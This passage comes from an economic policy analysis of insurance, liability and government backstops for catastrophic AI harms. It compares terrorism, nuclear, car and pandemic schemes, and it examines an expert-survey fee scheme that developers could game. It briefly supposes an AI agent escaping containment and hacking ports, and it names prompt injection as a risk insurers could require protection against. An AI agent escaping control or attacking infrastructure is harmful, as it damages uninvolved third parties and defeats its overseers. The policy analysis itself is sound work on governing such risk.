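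They offer two explanations, and only the first is moral hazard. Free federal reinsurance may have made insurers less cautious. Alternatively, insurers may have had less control over their terrorism risks, because TRIA requires them to offer terrorism cover to all their commercial property customers. An insurer with too many clients in lower Manhattan can't reduce that concentration by refusing to offer them terrorism cover.

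The evidence that TRIA made insurers careless about concentration is suggestive but weak. The effect was significant for property and not for terrorism, but that does not prove that the two effects differ, especially since the property effect was only marginally significant in some estimates. All the Marsh data also came from a single year, five years after TRIA began, so the researchers could not compare insurers' behaviour before and after the law.

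It is even weaker evidence about victims. An insurer might hold too many policies in one city even if a port it insures keeps all the guards and barriers it would have had anyway. Nobody seems to have shown that companies with terrorism cover spend less on protection, or that TRIA reduced such spending.

The federal subsidy's effect on companies' security spending would be hard to measure, because there are no TRIA claims to compare and the guards who might stop a bomber also stop thieves. The effect may also be small. In the Marsh data, terrorism cover cost an average of 59 cents per $1,000, or $592,000 a year for $1 billion of cover. If better security earned a 20% discount, a company with that much cover would save about $118,000 a year. A single guard post staffed around the clock costs about $175,000 a year at $20 an hour. Even without a federal subsidy, terrorism premiums would have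 to be much higher, or the discounts much larger, before the savings paid for many guards.

Companies do not seem to think hard about terrorism cover. About 80% of those in the sample with terrorism insurance had bought the same limit as for their property insurance, which is the amount TRIA requires insurers to offer. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues call this anchoring, meaning that buyers stick close to the first figure they see.

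Natural disasters provide somewhat better evidence about insured victims. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) used surveys from Germany and the United States to examine whether people with disaster insurance prepared less, and found no moral hazard. But cautious people may be more likely both to buy insurance and to protect their homes, which could hide a real effect. The result also may not hold for businesses, because people have reasons to protect a home that do not apply to a warehouse.

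### No-fault car insurance

Car insurance offers the most direct comparison between first-party and third-party cover. Traditionally, Americans injured in a crash had to show that another driver was at fault, and that driver's liability insurer paid them. In the 1970s, several states passed no-fault laws, under which injured people claimed their medical bills and lost wages from their own insurers and gave up the right to sue over less serious injuries. Congress would create a similar arrangement if it backed first-party cyber insurance for ports and barred them from suing AI developers except over the largest losses.

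Economists expected drivers to take less care when no-fault laws made them less likely to be sued. Cohen and Dehejia (2004), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, tested this with data from every state between 1970 and 1998. They estimated that these laws increased traffic deaths by more than 5%. They also found that insuring more drivers led to more deaths, which suggests that ordinary liability insurance creates moral hazard too.

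By contrast, a later RAND review, *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Anderson, Heaton and Carroll, 2010), found no conclusive evidence that no-fault laws had increased accidents.

The RAND conclusion seems safer. States chose whether to adopt no-fault, and over the same decades they also changed their speed limits, drink-driving laws and seat belt rules, so the effect of any one law is hard to isolate. Deaths are also an awkward test because, in most no-fault states, the family of someone killed in a crash could still sue the driver responsible. The laws therefore hardly changed liability for the accidents that Cohen and Dehejia counted, and would have raised deaths only by making drivers more careless in general.

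No-fault laws may also have reduced drivers' incentive to be careful less than they appeared to. Before these laws, a careless driver's insurer usually paid the victim, so the driver mainly risked a higher premium. Insurers in no-fault states could still charge more to drivers with bad records. Drivers also have a strong reason to avoid crashes regardless of law or insurance, because they could be hurt themselves.

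### How far the results carry to AI developers

Michigan had more than 1,500 leaks a year before it closed its fund, enough for insurers to learn that old steel tanks leak and for researchers to detect a fall of a fifth. AI catastrophes would be too rare for either. If five developers each had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, together they would cause about five in a century. If risk-priced insurance made each developer a fifth safer, they would cause about four, and nobody could tell from the count that the insurance had worked.

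The Michigan study is strong evidence that a flat fee can make firms less careful, but it doesn't show how much less careful a backstop would make AI developers. It is most relevant to proposals for the government to indemnify developers for a fixed fee. It is less relevant to a backstop that starts above billions of dollars of private cover, because a developer would still pay for its ordinary accidents, directly or through its premiums. Michigan's fund paid for ordinary leaks, which typically cost $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early 1990s.

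Michigan could also turn to private insurers, who were willing to sell the full $1 million of cover the law required and knew which features of a tank to base premiums on. No insurer now sells $100 billion of cover to an AI developer, so if the government closed a flat-fee AI scheme, the top layer of cover might disappear. The government could charge risk-based fees itself, but none of the fuel tank funds that Yin and colleagues knew of took even an owner's past leaks into account.

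Insurers have sometimes used claims data to make an industry safer. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims to identify better practices and helped sharply reduce deaths. Frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophic claims, so they propose basing premiums partly on models' safety test results. This could work, but nobody yet knows whether a good test score predicts a lower chance of catastrophe.

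The Texas result applies moderately well to frontier AI developers. A developer with $20 billion in assets is much richer than a small oil producer, but it is just as judgment-proof if it causes $1 trillion of harm. The benefits might be smaller for AI, though. In Texas, larger firms with better records could take over from the firms that cut back, but the leading AI developers are already among the largest in their industry, and a safer competitor may not exist.

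If Trout is right that insurance matters most for accidents that harm outsiders, AI is a more promising case for insurance than the evidence from small, frequent losses suggests. But Trout expects the full benefit only if policymakers steer developers towards one specialised insurer. Michigan's tank owners bought cover from several competing insurers, so their experience does not test this arrangement.

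The TRIA study's findings apply poorly to AI catastrophes, because there are so few developers to insure that an insurer could hardly avoid concentrated risks. A more relevant question is whether insurers inspect their customers less thoroughly when the government will pay for the largest losses, but the study did not measure inspections.

No-fault car insurance is also a poor guide to developers, although it comes closest to comparing the two designs. It involved millions of drivers and mostly modest losses, and a driver who causes a crash may be badly hurt. The managers of an AI developer could cause a disaster at a port thousands of miles away without being in physical danger, so weakening their liability could matter more than weakening a driver's.

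## Who ends up paying the premium

If Congress charged AI developers for a backstop, the developers would pay the Treasury but probably recover some of the money from their customers. The container port would do the same with the premium for its own insurance. The party that pays the premium may therefore bear only a small part of the cost.

### How a levy moves through prices

Suppose developers sell access to AI agents for $100 a month, and a new levy costs them $3 for each subscription. If they add the full $3 to the price, some customers leave, but if they add nothing, they earn less from each subscription and offer fewer of them. In a competitive market, the price settles between $100 and $103.

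Where it settles depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity, $\varepsilon_D$, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. The supply elasticity, $\varepsilon_S$, is the percentage by which developers cut what they offer when the amount they keep falls by 1%. For a small charge on each unit sold, the share that buyers bear is

$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_D}$$

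With a supply elasticity of 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, customers bear two thirds of the levy. If the levy is $3 and the original price was $100, customers pay $102 and developers keep $99. The 2% higher price reduces demand by 2%, and the 1% fall in what developers keep reduces supply by 2%, so supply still equals demand.

The split would be the same if Congress charged customers the $3 instead. Developers would have to lower their price to $99 to keep enough customers, who would again pay $102 in total. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for taxes they owe on their use of its models, so such a charge could appear as a separate line on the bill, but that wouldn't change who bears it.

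The elasticities can change over time. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed billions of dollars to buying computing power, while its customers can leave whenever they like. A developer that must pay for its computers anyway has little reason to sell less, which makes supply inelastic at first. If the supply elasticity were 0.5 and the demand elasticity 2, customers would bear only 60 cents of the $3. Their share would rise as the commitments expired and developers could cut back. (All of these elasticities are illustrative.)

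Under a risk-priced premium, careless developers pay more than careful ones. If one developer's premium is $3 more per subscription than its rivals' and it raises its price to cover the difference, its customers can switch. In a fully competitive market, it could not pass on any of the difference. Customers may therefore pay much of a charge that every developer faces, while shareholders pay most of the extra charge for being riskier than competitors. This favours risk pricing, because the extra charge falls mostly on the company that can reduce the risk.

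Developers pass less of a flat yearly fee on to customers at first. If a developer owes $300 million a year however many subscriptions it sells, the fee doesn't change the cost of supplying one more. The most profitable price therefore stays the same, and shareholders pay the fee. Over several years, the fee may drive out a small developer or discourage a new one from entering, and the remaining companies may then be able to charge more.

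Only a few companies sell frontier models, so the competitive formula is a rough guide. If each additional subscription costs the same to supply, competing developers would pass on the whole $3 levy. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve would raise its price by only $1.50, because a larger increase would lose too many profitable customers. But if demand elasticity were 3 at every price, the monopolist would charge one and a half times its cost, so the levy would raise its price by $4.50. Market power can therefore make customers pay less than the full levy or more than all of it, depending on the shape of the demand curve, which is hard to know in advance.

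### What potential victims pay for terrorism cover

With first-party cover, potential victims pay to insure themselves against harm that someone else might cause. Under TRIA, for example, hotels, ports and office landlords pay the premiums for terrorism cover.

According to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) from the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office, insurers earned about $4 billion in terrorism premiums in 2025, and captives earned another $700 million from the companies that own them. From 2003 to 2025, insurers other than captives earned $64.1 billion. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, so the premiums businesses paid over those 23 years would roughly cover one attack of that size.

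Most businesses pay little for terrorism insurance. Where insurers charged separately for it, they charged an average of between 2.3% and 2.8% of the policy's premium from 2023 to 2025. About 31% of policies, weighted by premium, included it at no extra charge. In 2025, $1 million of terrorism cover cost an average of $27 in policies that also insured other risks and $554 in standalone terrorism policies eligible for federal support, which mostly attract businesses at higher risk.

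The share of businesses that buy terrorism cover depends on how the Treasury counts them. The Treasury's figures leave out workers' compensation insurance, which must always cover terrorism.

| Share with terrorism cover, measured by | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of policies | 79% | 76% |
| Premiums | 58% | 56% |
| Maximum payouts for property | 51% | 41% |
| Maximum payouts for liability | 59% | 77% |

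Three quarters of policies include terrorism cover, but these account for only 41% of the total property cover. Businesses with very large property policies seem more likely to turn down terrorism cover. The Federal Insurance Office could not tell whether the recent decline had to do with terrorism or with the insurance market generally. Changes of 10 and 18 percentage points in a single year are large enough that a few big insurers may be responsible. After a serious attack, many property owners would probably have to pay for their own losses or ask Congress for emergency aid.

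Those who do pay premiums may pass them on. Many commercial leases require tenants to reimburse the landlord for insurance, but a tenant who expects that bill will offer less rent. Office buildings cannot move, so their supply is inelastic for years. Whatever the lease required, with a supply elasticity of 0.1 and a demand elasticity of 1, tenants would bear about 9% of the cost and landlords the rest.

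Employees may also bear part of the premium. Insurers collected $1.1 billion in terrorism premiums through workers' compensation in 2025. Where they charged for terrorism, the charge made up 19% of the workers' compensation premium in Washington, DC, but 0.3% in Vermont. Gruber and Krueger (1991), in *The Incidence of Mandated Employer-Provided Insurance*, found that employers recovered most of the cost of workers' compensation by paying lower wages. If the same holds for terrorism premiums, people who work near likely targets in Washington help pay for their coverage through lower wages.

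### The federal layer that nobody pays for in advance

TRIA charges insurers nothing in advance for the federal share of losses, so taxpayers carry that risk for free. In the earlier example of a bombed port, the Treasury would pay $440 million of a $950 million claim. If the chance of such an attack were 1 in 1,000 each year, the Treasury's expected payout would be $440,000 a year, and a private reinsurer would charge more than that to cover the same risk.

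Insurers probably pass much of this saving on to customers. The Federal Insurance Office notes that workers' compensation rates are based on cost estimates that take the federal programme into account, which suggests that employers pay less because of it. Aon, an insurance broker, told the Treasury that the programme had reduced the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80% since it began. But Aon earns money from arranging this cover, and prices would probably have fallen anyway as the shock of the 2001 attacks faded.

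The companies that would gain most from the free layer may be those that insure themselves through their own insurers, called captives. An insurer's deductible under TRIA is a share of its premiums, and captives usually collect little premium for the size of the risk they cover, so their deductibles are small relative to that risk. In 2025 the Treasury asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey, and captives would have received 98% of the federal money. In a larger scenario the next year, an attack on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, captives would have received $2.2 billion of the $4.8 billion in federal payments, or 46%, although they collect only about 15% of terrorism premiums.

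In both scenarios, the Treasury would recover everything it had paid, plus 40%, through a surcharge on all eligible commercial policies, including those of businesses that had declined terrorism cover.

A free layer for AI accidents built on the same formula would probably also favour captives, including any that the large developers set up.

### Where a developer's premium goes

Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If Anthropic had to pay $1 billion a year for a government backstop, the fee would be about 3% of its revenue at that pace. If customers bore the whole fee, a company spending $200,000 a year on Anthropic's models would pay about $6,000 more.

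Anthropic could quickly try to pass the premium on to its customers. Under its standard terms, new prices take effect within 30 days of publication unless a customer has agreed to something else. But customers can end the agreement at any time, so competitors' prices limit how much Anthropic can add to its own.

Shareholders bear whatever part of the fee the company can't pass on, and those who own the shares when Congress announces the law bear nearly all of it. Suppose shareholders bear $400 million of the fee every year. If investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company's value falls by $4 billion as soon as they expect the fee. Someone who buys shares the following week loses nothing, because the price has already fallen. A free backstop instead gives a windfall to whoever owns the shares when Congress announces it.

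It is harder for a single developer to pass its premium on to employees, because AI researchers can move to a rival if their salaries are cut. Researchers paid partly in shares would still lose some money as shareholders. Chipmakers and cloud companies could also lose money if developers bought less computing power, but Anthropic's existing commitments protect its suppliers for a while.

### What nuclear operators' liability limit is worth

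The Price-Anderson Act limits what the owners of American reactors owe after an accident, which saves them the cost of insuring against larger losses. Economists measure this subsidy as the average yearly harm above the limit, and their estimates vary widely.

Dubin and Rothwell's *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990) estimated the subsidy at $60 million per reactor per year under the rules before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the industry's contributions in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected the calculation and reduced the second figure to $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) estimated it at about $600,000.

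The estimates vary partly because of the change in the limit and the correction. But the main difficulty is that no American accident has come close to the limit, so economists have to guess how often one would. Dubin and Rothwell started from what private insurers charged for the first layer of cover, which is some evidence of the risk of small accidents but very little evidence of the risk of huge ones.

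The estimated subsidy depends heavily on how much rarer larger accidents are assumed to be. Suppose the chance that a reactor causes more than $500 million of harm is 1 in 10,000 each year, the operators' liability is capped at $13 billion, and the worst possible accident costs $500 billion. If accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare, the subsidy is about $180,000 per reactor per year. If they are only about three times as rare, it is $2.7 million. Both assumptions fit the record of small accidents.

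Any of the more recent figures would make little difference to electricity bills. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, argues that a subsidy of $2.3 million a year could not make nuclear power much more expensive. Its example is a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at 8.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average American price in 2006. Such a reactor would earn about $670 million a year, so the subsidy would be about 0.3% of its revenue, or about 3% if the subsidy were $22 million.

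An average price doesn't show who would lose in an accident. Unless Congress votes to compensate victims for damage above the liability limit, the subsidy never appears in the federal budget, and the people who live near the damaged reactor bear the uncompensated losses to their homes and health.

An estimate of the subsidy for AI would be even less reliable. Economists know how many reactors there are and roughly how much damage a meltdown can do. For an AI model that does not exist yet, they would have to guess both the chance of a catastrophe and the largest loss it could cause, so a legislator could get almost any subsidy figure by choosing the assumptions.

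### How contracts move the cost again

Even when the law makes one party liable, a contract can shift the cost to another. Anthropic's standard terms contain the same 12-month limit on liability as OpenAI's. They also exclude liability for lost profits, revenue and data, even when the customer sues for negligence.

With the 12-month limit alone, each freight company in the earlier example could recover up to $200,000. Under terms like Anthropic's, it might recover nothing for its lost income. The company or its own insurer would then bear the loss.

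The customer may also have to pay for claims against the developer. Anthropic requires customers to defend it and pay any damages a court awards when someone sues over data or prompts the customer supplied, or over use that broke Anthropic's rules. The 12-month limit doesn't apply to this obligation. If the food companies sued the developer over $1.5 million of spoiled food, and the developer argued that the claim arose from the freight company's delivery records, the freight company might owe the whole amount. A court could read the clause more narrowly, but if a law made developers strictly liable and left such clauses in place, deployers might still end up paying some of the cost.

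For copyright, the cost goes in the other direction, because Anthropic's promise to protect its customers also has no limit. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company disclosed these uncapped indemnities to investors in its prospectus. A publisher that uses the model needs less copyright insurance of its own. Anthropic's shareholders carry that risk instead, and its other customers share the cost if the company includes it in its prices.

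In theory, none of this changes the total cost for companies that understand what they sign. A customer who accepts more risk should insist on a lower price, and one who gets more protection should be willing to pay for it. A large bank with its own lawyers may bargain this way, but a small freight company that accepts the standard terms online probably doesn't.

The container port never agreed to any terms, so the liability limits don't bind it. The limits may fail even against customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its liability limits might not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims over what agents do, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If courts refused to apply such limits, developers' premiums would rise, and customers would probably pay part of the increase.

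### Dangers that never reach the price

When victims insure themselves, the price of a dangerous product can stay too low. Hanson and Logue (1990) observe in *The First-Party Insurance Externality* that a consumer's own insurer rarely adjusts the premium based on which products the consumer buys, how many, or how carefully the consumer uses them.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between two household robots. One costs $1,000 and causes its owner $50 in medical bills on average. The other costs $950 and causes $200 on average. A well-informed shopper without insurance would compare $1,050 with $1,150 and buy the safer robot. A shopper whose health insurer pays the bills, and charges the same premium either way, would compare $1,000 with $950 and buy the more dangerous one. Each purchase of the more dangerous robot costs the insurer an extra $150 on average, which it recovers from all its policyholders.

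If the manufacturers had to pay for the injuries, the robots would cost about $1,050 and $1,150. The shopper would then choose the safer one because it was cheaper, even without knowing the accident rates. Hanson and Logue use this argument to support enterprise liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm its products cause whether or not it was careless. They would also bar the manufacturer from using the victim's carelessness as a defense.

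Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* applies the argument to physical injuries from AI, such as self-driving cars or medical systems, because health and disability insurers don't base premiums on how much a customer relies on AI products. This is unlikely to change for individual health insurance, since American law lets insurers vary premiums only by age, location, family size and tobacco use.

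Commercial insurers have more freedom to vary premiums. They could charge a freight company less for using an AI model with a good safety record, which would give developers a reason to compete on safety. So far, few seem to do this, because most of the policies that would cover losses caused by AI don't mention it.

The container port's case is harder to fix because the port never chose the agent that broke into it. The port's insurer could measure every weakness in its network and charge exactly the right premium, which would encourage the port to keep backups. But the price that the developer's customers pay for the agent would still leave out the danger to ports. Only a charge on the developer, through liability or a levy, could add that danger to the price.

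### The case for letting victims buy their own cover

Putting the cost into the product's price has a disadvantage too, because some people would pay twice for the same cover. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that supporters of strict enterprise liability overlook how much it would add to the cost of compensating victims. Many victims already have health insurance or other first-party cover. An insured patient injured by a surgical robot has already paid for cover for the treatment, and under strict liability the price of the operation would also include the manufacturer's cover for the same treatment. If the health insurer recovers its money from the manufacturer, the double payment is smaller, but some of the saving goes to legal fees.

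Victims who buy their own insurance can also choose how much coverage to buy. A port that could divert ships to a second terminal might insure a week's income, while one with nowhere to send them might insure three months' income. A developer's liability insurer can't offer that choice, because it must prepare for whatever a court awards.

Liability can also make poorer customers subsidize richer ones, as the legal scholar George Priest argued about faulty products in the 1980s. Suppose two people buy the same AI product, and each has a 1 in 20,000 chance of an injury that costs a year's earnings. One earns $200,000 a year and the other $40,000, so their expected damages are $10 and $2. The manufacturer has to charge them the same price, so it adds $6 for each. The poorer customer pays three times what the protection is worth to them. If they bought disability insurance instead, each would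 pay roughly in proportion to their earnings.

These are good reasons to prefer first-party cover for customers who know what they are buying and already have insurance. They are weaker for a catastrophe that harms outsiders, who would have to insure against an accident they could not foresee, caused by a product that benefited the developer's customers. The poorest victims may have no disability insurance at all, and for them a small overcharge on a product may be better than no compensation. Even large businesses often leave their property uninsured against terrorism when they have the choice, which suggests that many potential victims would not buy first-party cover.

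### Victims in other countries

The designers of an American scheme also have to decide how to treat foreign victims, who do not pay American insurance premiums. TRIA mostly avoids the issue by covering only damage in the United States, but an escaped agent could reach foreign computers as easily as American ones.

Suppose an American developer's agent shut down the ports that Transnet runs in South Africa. A first-party backstop for American businesses would not cover Transnet, which would not have paid into it. A backstop for the developer's liability could pay Transnet's claim if an American court accepted it. American taxpayers might then cover the largest losses of a foreign company that had never contributed.

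A levy on AI subscriptions would spread the cost further, because developers sell to customers abroad. A bank in Johannesburg would pay part of the levy through higher subscription prices, though Transnet might not. Congress could still limit the federal layer to American victims, which would save money and probably be popular. The bank would then help pay to insure ports in California but not the port of Durban, which its own customers depend on.

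## Whether a backstop can discipline the party that creates the risk

An insurer can influence only its own customers. Terrorism and pandemic schemes insure potential victims, so they can encourage a port to keep backups or a theatre to plan for closure, but they can't influence the terrorist or the virus. AI developers buy insurance themselves, which lets an insurer put pressure on the party that creates the risk. Even when a criminal misuses a model, the insurer can check the developer's safeguards. Trout nevertheless writes that "insurers will never replace the police" and limits the argument to accidents.

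### Whether the state becomes more careful

Governments can make attacks and outbreaks less likely through policing, intelligence, disease surveillance and vaccines. A government that has promised to pay for the losses might therefore try harder to prevent them.

For terrorism, the promise to cover losses adds very little to the government's incentive to prevent attacks. A $100 billion attack might cost the Treasury about $45 billion under TRIA. If the chance of such an attack is 1% a year, the expected cost is $450 million a year, and surcharges on policies would recover much of it. By comparison, the Department of Homeland Security spends tens of billions of dollars a year. Governments had a much stronger reason to prevent attacks long before TRIA existed, because attacks kill people and end political careers.

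Voters may weaken the incentive further. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, estimated that a dollar spent on preparing for disasters in the United States saved about $15 in later damage. They also found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation. Covid-19 fits this pattern. Congress spent trillions of dollars on relief but never funded most of the roughly $65 billion that the Biden administration requested in 2021 to prepare for the next pandemic.

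Exposure to losses seems to make a government collect information. According to an article in AI Frontiers, the Treasury has requested loss estimates, such as those for Newark and Ashburn, every year since 2016. The article suggests similar requests for AI. If insurers had to estimate their losses from an escaped agent, some would probably discover that they had insured too many companies that use the same software. That would help them survive such an accident but wouldn't make it less likely.

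### Laboratories as an exception

Some pandemics could be caused by a party that is able to buy insurance. Laboratories sometimes make viruses more transmissible or more deadly in order to study them, and an infected worker could carry such a virus outside. In 2016 Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed in *Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis* that the price of this research should include the cost of its risk. Laboratories could buy liability insurance, or an official body could estimate the expected harm and add it to the price of the grant. Funders would then have a reason to prefer a safer experiment that answered the same question.

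The difficulty is deciding how large the premium should be. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that a year of such work on influenza in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. If a pandemic costs $10 trillion, even the lower figure means $1 billion of expected harm a year, and a premium equal to that harm would far exceed any laboratory's budget. Ron Fouchier, whose own laboratory did some of this research, put the risk at less than one pandemic in 33 billion years, which would make the fair premium at most about $300 a year.

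No insurer would sell $10 trillion of cover, and the premium for a $1 billion policy would reflect only a ten-thousandth of that harm. Victims would also have to prove where the virus came from, and scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19. The official charge avoids both problems because the laboratory pays it before anyone is ill, but someone would have to set the charge, choosing between $300 and $1 billion.

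### What an insurer can do to a developer

A catastrophe insurer has to base its premium on the developer's precautions. It can't rely on raising the premium after a claim, as car insurers do after a crash, because the first claim may be the last. Drawing on conversations with insurers, Trout reports that a developer might pay 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. At Trout's rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, and a 20% discount for better containment would save the developer $3.6 million to $6 million of that.

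To offer a discount for good containment, the insurer has to be able to inspect it. It could ask for logs of agents' actions, read internal incident reports and send its own testers to attempt an escape. Monitoring can also change behaviour. One American study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer track them became 30% safer. But those drivers were already safer than average, and a careless developer might refuse monitoring.

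An insurer can also make a precaution a condition of cover, as many cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. This requires less knowledge than pricing, because the insurer only has to know that a measure is worth having, not how much it reduces the risk. For example, an insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which hidden text hijacks an AI agent.

Refusing cover is a weak threat where insurance is voluntary, because the developer can operate without it. Where the law requires insurance, a refusal stops the developer from operating. That is a lot of power for a private company to have over its customer, and a public fund might find it politically impossible to use.

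Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay honest because insurers lose money when they misjudge a car. If AI developers hire private verifiers to certify their models, nobody involved loses money when a certificate is wrong. If liability insurance were compulsory, the developers' insurers would lose money over such mistakes.

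Investors could also discipline developers by charging careless ones more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Suppose a developer needs $500 million of protection from such bonds. If investors demand 9% a year for the risk from a careless developer and 5% for the risk from a careful one, the careless developer would pay $20 million more each year.

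How hard an insurer works to reduce risk depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay. Suppose an inspection programme costs $5 million a year and halves the annual chance of a $100 billion accident, from 0.5% to 0.25%. The programme prevents $250 million of expected harm a year, but an insurer with a $500 million policy limit saves only $1.25 million, so it won't pay for the programme. The insurer would break even at a limit of $2 billion. A backstop that starts paying at too low a level of losses can therefore leave the insurer with little reason to inspect, even if the developer's own retention is large.

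### American Nuclear Insurers

The closest working example is American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that share the risk of American reactors. It is the country's only nuclear liability insurance pool, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Since operators must have this insurance, they can't switch to a more lenient competitor.

The pool has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff and sends them to inspect the plants regularly. (The inspectors stationed full time at the plants work for the NRC.) The insurer's engineers use what they find to set an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the basic premium. If two identical reactors had a basic premium of $1 million and the inspectors rated one of them poorly, its operator might pay $1.2 million. (The figures are illustrative.)

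The ratings seem to reflect real differences in safety. Trout, drawing on research by John Gudgel, reports that they correlate with the NRC's findings and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's safety body. The correlation with the index is better evidence because the index is usually private, whereas the insurer could simply be relying on the NRC's reports.

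A correlation doesn't show that the surcharge made any plant safer. An operator whose reactor earns hundreds of millions of dollars a year would hardly notice an extra $200,000. The inspections may matter more, along with the operator's knowledge that it can't run a plant without insurance. The insurer's influence is also hard to separate from that of the NRC, which can shut a reactor down. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, treats the system as a partnership between government, insurers and power companies, which is probably right.

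The insurers also seem to have judged the overall danger better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the government's best-known estimate at the time was one in every 20,000 years. In 1992 a review of actual events found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from that accident instead of foreseeing it.

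Nuclear insurers have remained cautious, and the most they will cover at one site has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation. For larger losses, reactor operators must contribute up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Because all operators share the bill for an accident, each has a reason to worry about the least safe among them. But sharing future losses was apparently not enough on its own, since Congress created this shared layer in 1975 and operators set up an effective body to police each other only after Three Mile Island in 1979.

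An insurer of AI developers would start with less information about the risk than an insurer of nuclear plants. American reactors use a few well-understood designs, and a plant changes little in the six months after an inspection. In that time, an AI developer may have trained a new model with abilities the inspectors never tested.

### A government fee based on expert surveys

If private insurers can't price the largest risks, a government could try, but its record of doing so is poor. The fee that nuclear operators once paid for federal indemnity was proportional to their reactor's maximum power, so an operator could reduce it only by building a smaller reactor. Oil companies pay a fixed tax on each barrel into the federal Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, however carefully they ship their oil.

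Trout's 2024 indemnity scheme is an attempt to do better:

1. A government agency chooses the disasters to consider and estimates the harm each would do.
2. Every year it asks experts, including the developers, how likely a model trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause each disaster.
3. It pays the experts according to a scoring rule that rewards honest answers.
4. It multiplies the estimated chance by the harm to set a fee, which the developer pays for each training run.
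5. It spends the money on public purposes, including safety research.

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and the experts put its chance at 0.05%, the fee is $50 million. A developer that persuaded the experts it had halved the risk would save $25 million on its next run.

The scoring rule in the third step is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It is meant for questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each expert gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The main part of the score for giving answer $k$ is

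$$\ln\left(\frac{x_k}{y_k}\right)$$

where $x_k$ is the share of experts who gave that answer and $y_k$ is the (geometric) average of the shares they predicted. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people expected. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

Honesty is rewarded because people treat their own experience as evidence of what others have seen. Suppose experts are asked whether a type of model is dangerous, and at first both answers seem equally likely. If it is dangerous, 60% of experts have seen warning signs, and if it isn't, 20% have. An expert who has seen the signs should put the chance of danger at 75% and expect half of the experts to answer yes. An expert who hasn't should put it at 33% and expect a third to answer yes.

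If the model is dangerous and everyone is honest, 60% answer yes. The average prediction is about 43%, so "yes" scores 0.34. If the model is safe, 20% answer yes against an average prediction of 36%, so "yes" scores −0.59. Weighting these scores by each expert's beliefs gives the following expected scores.

| Expert | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Has seen warning signs | 0.11 | −0.19 |
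| Has seen none | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both do better by telling the truth. If each point is worth $10,000, the first expert expects to gain about $1,100 from honesty and lose about $1,900 from lying.

A developer has much more than $3,000 at stake. Suppose the agency averages estimates from 100 respondents, and the average would be 0.05% if everyone answered honestly. A developer that answers zero instead lowers the average by a hundredth of its value and saves $500,000 on every run. Trout suggests either raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee.

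The second remedy creates a new temptation for developers to overstate each other's risk, which would raise their rivals' fees. If one developer put a rival's risk at 5%, the average of the remaining 99 answers would double, raising the rival's fee from $50 million to $100 million. Using the median instead of the average would largely prevent this.

Trout sees the rivalry as an advantage because each developer would be tempted to break any agreement to understate every risk. The scheme would also fine collusion heavily, reward whistleblowers and stop participants from polling the experts just before the survey. But a handful of companies that take part in the same survey every year could learn to rate each other leniently without discussing it.

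Finding independent experts who know enough to answer is a harder problem. The scoring rule rewards honesty only if each expert believes that most of the others will be honest, so Trout wants the vast majority to be independent. But the people who know most about an unreleased model work for its developer. Outsiders can honestly report uninformed guesses, and the scoring rule can't distinguish a shared error from the truth. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

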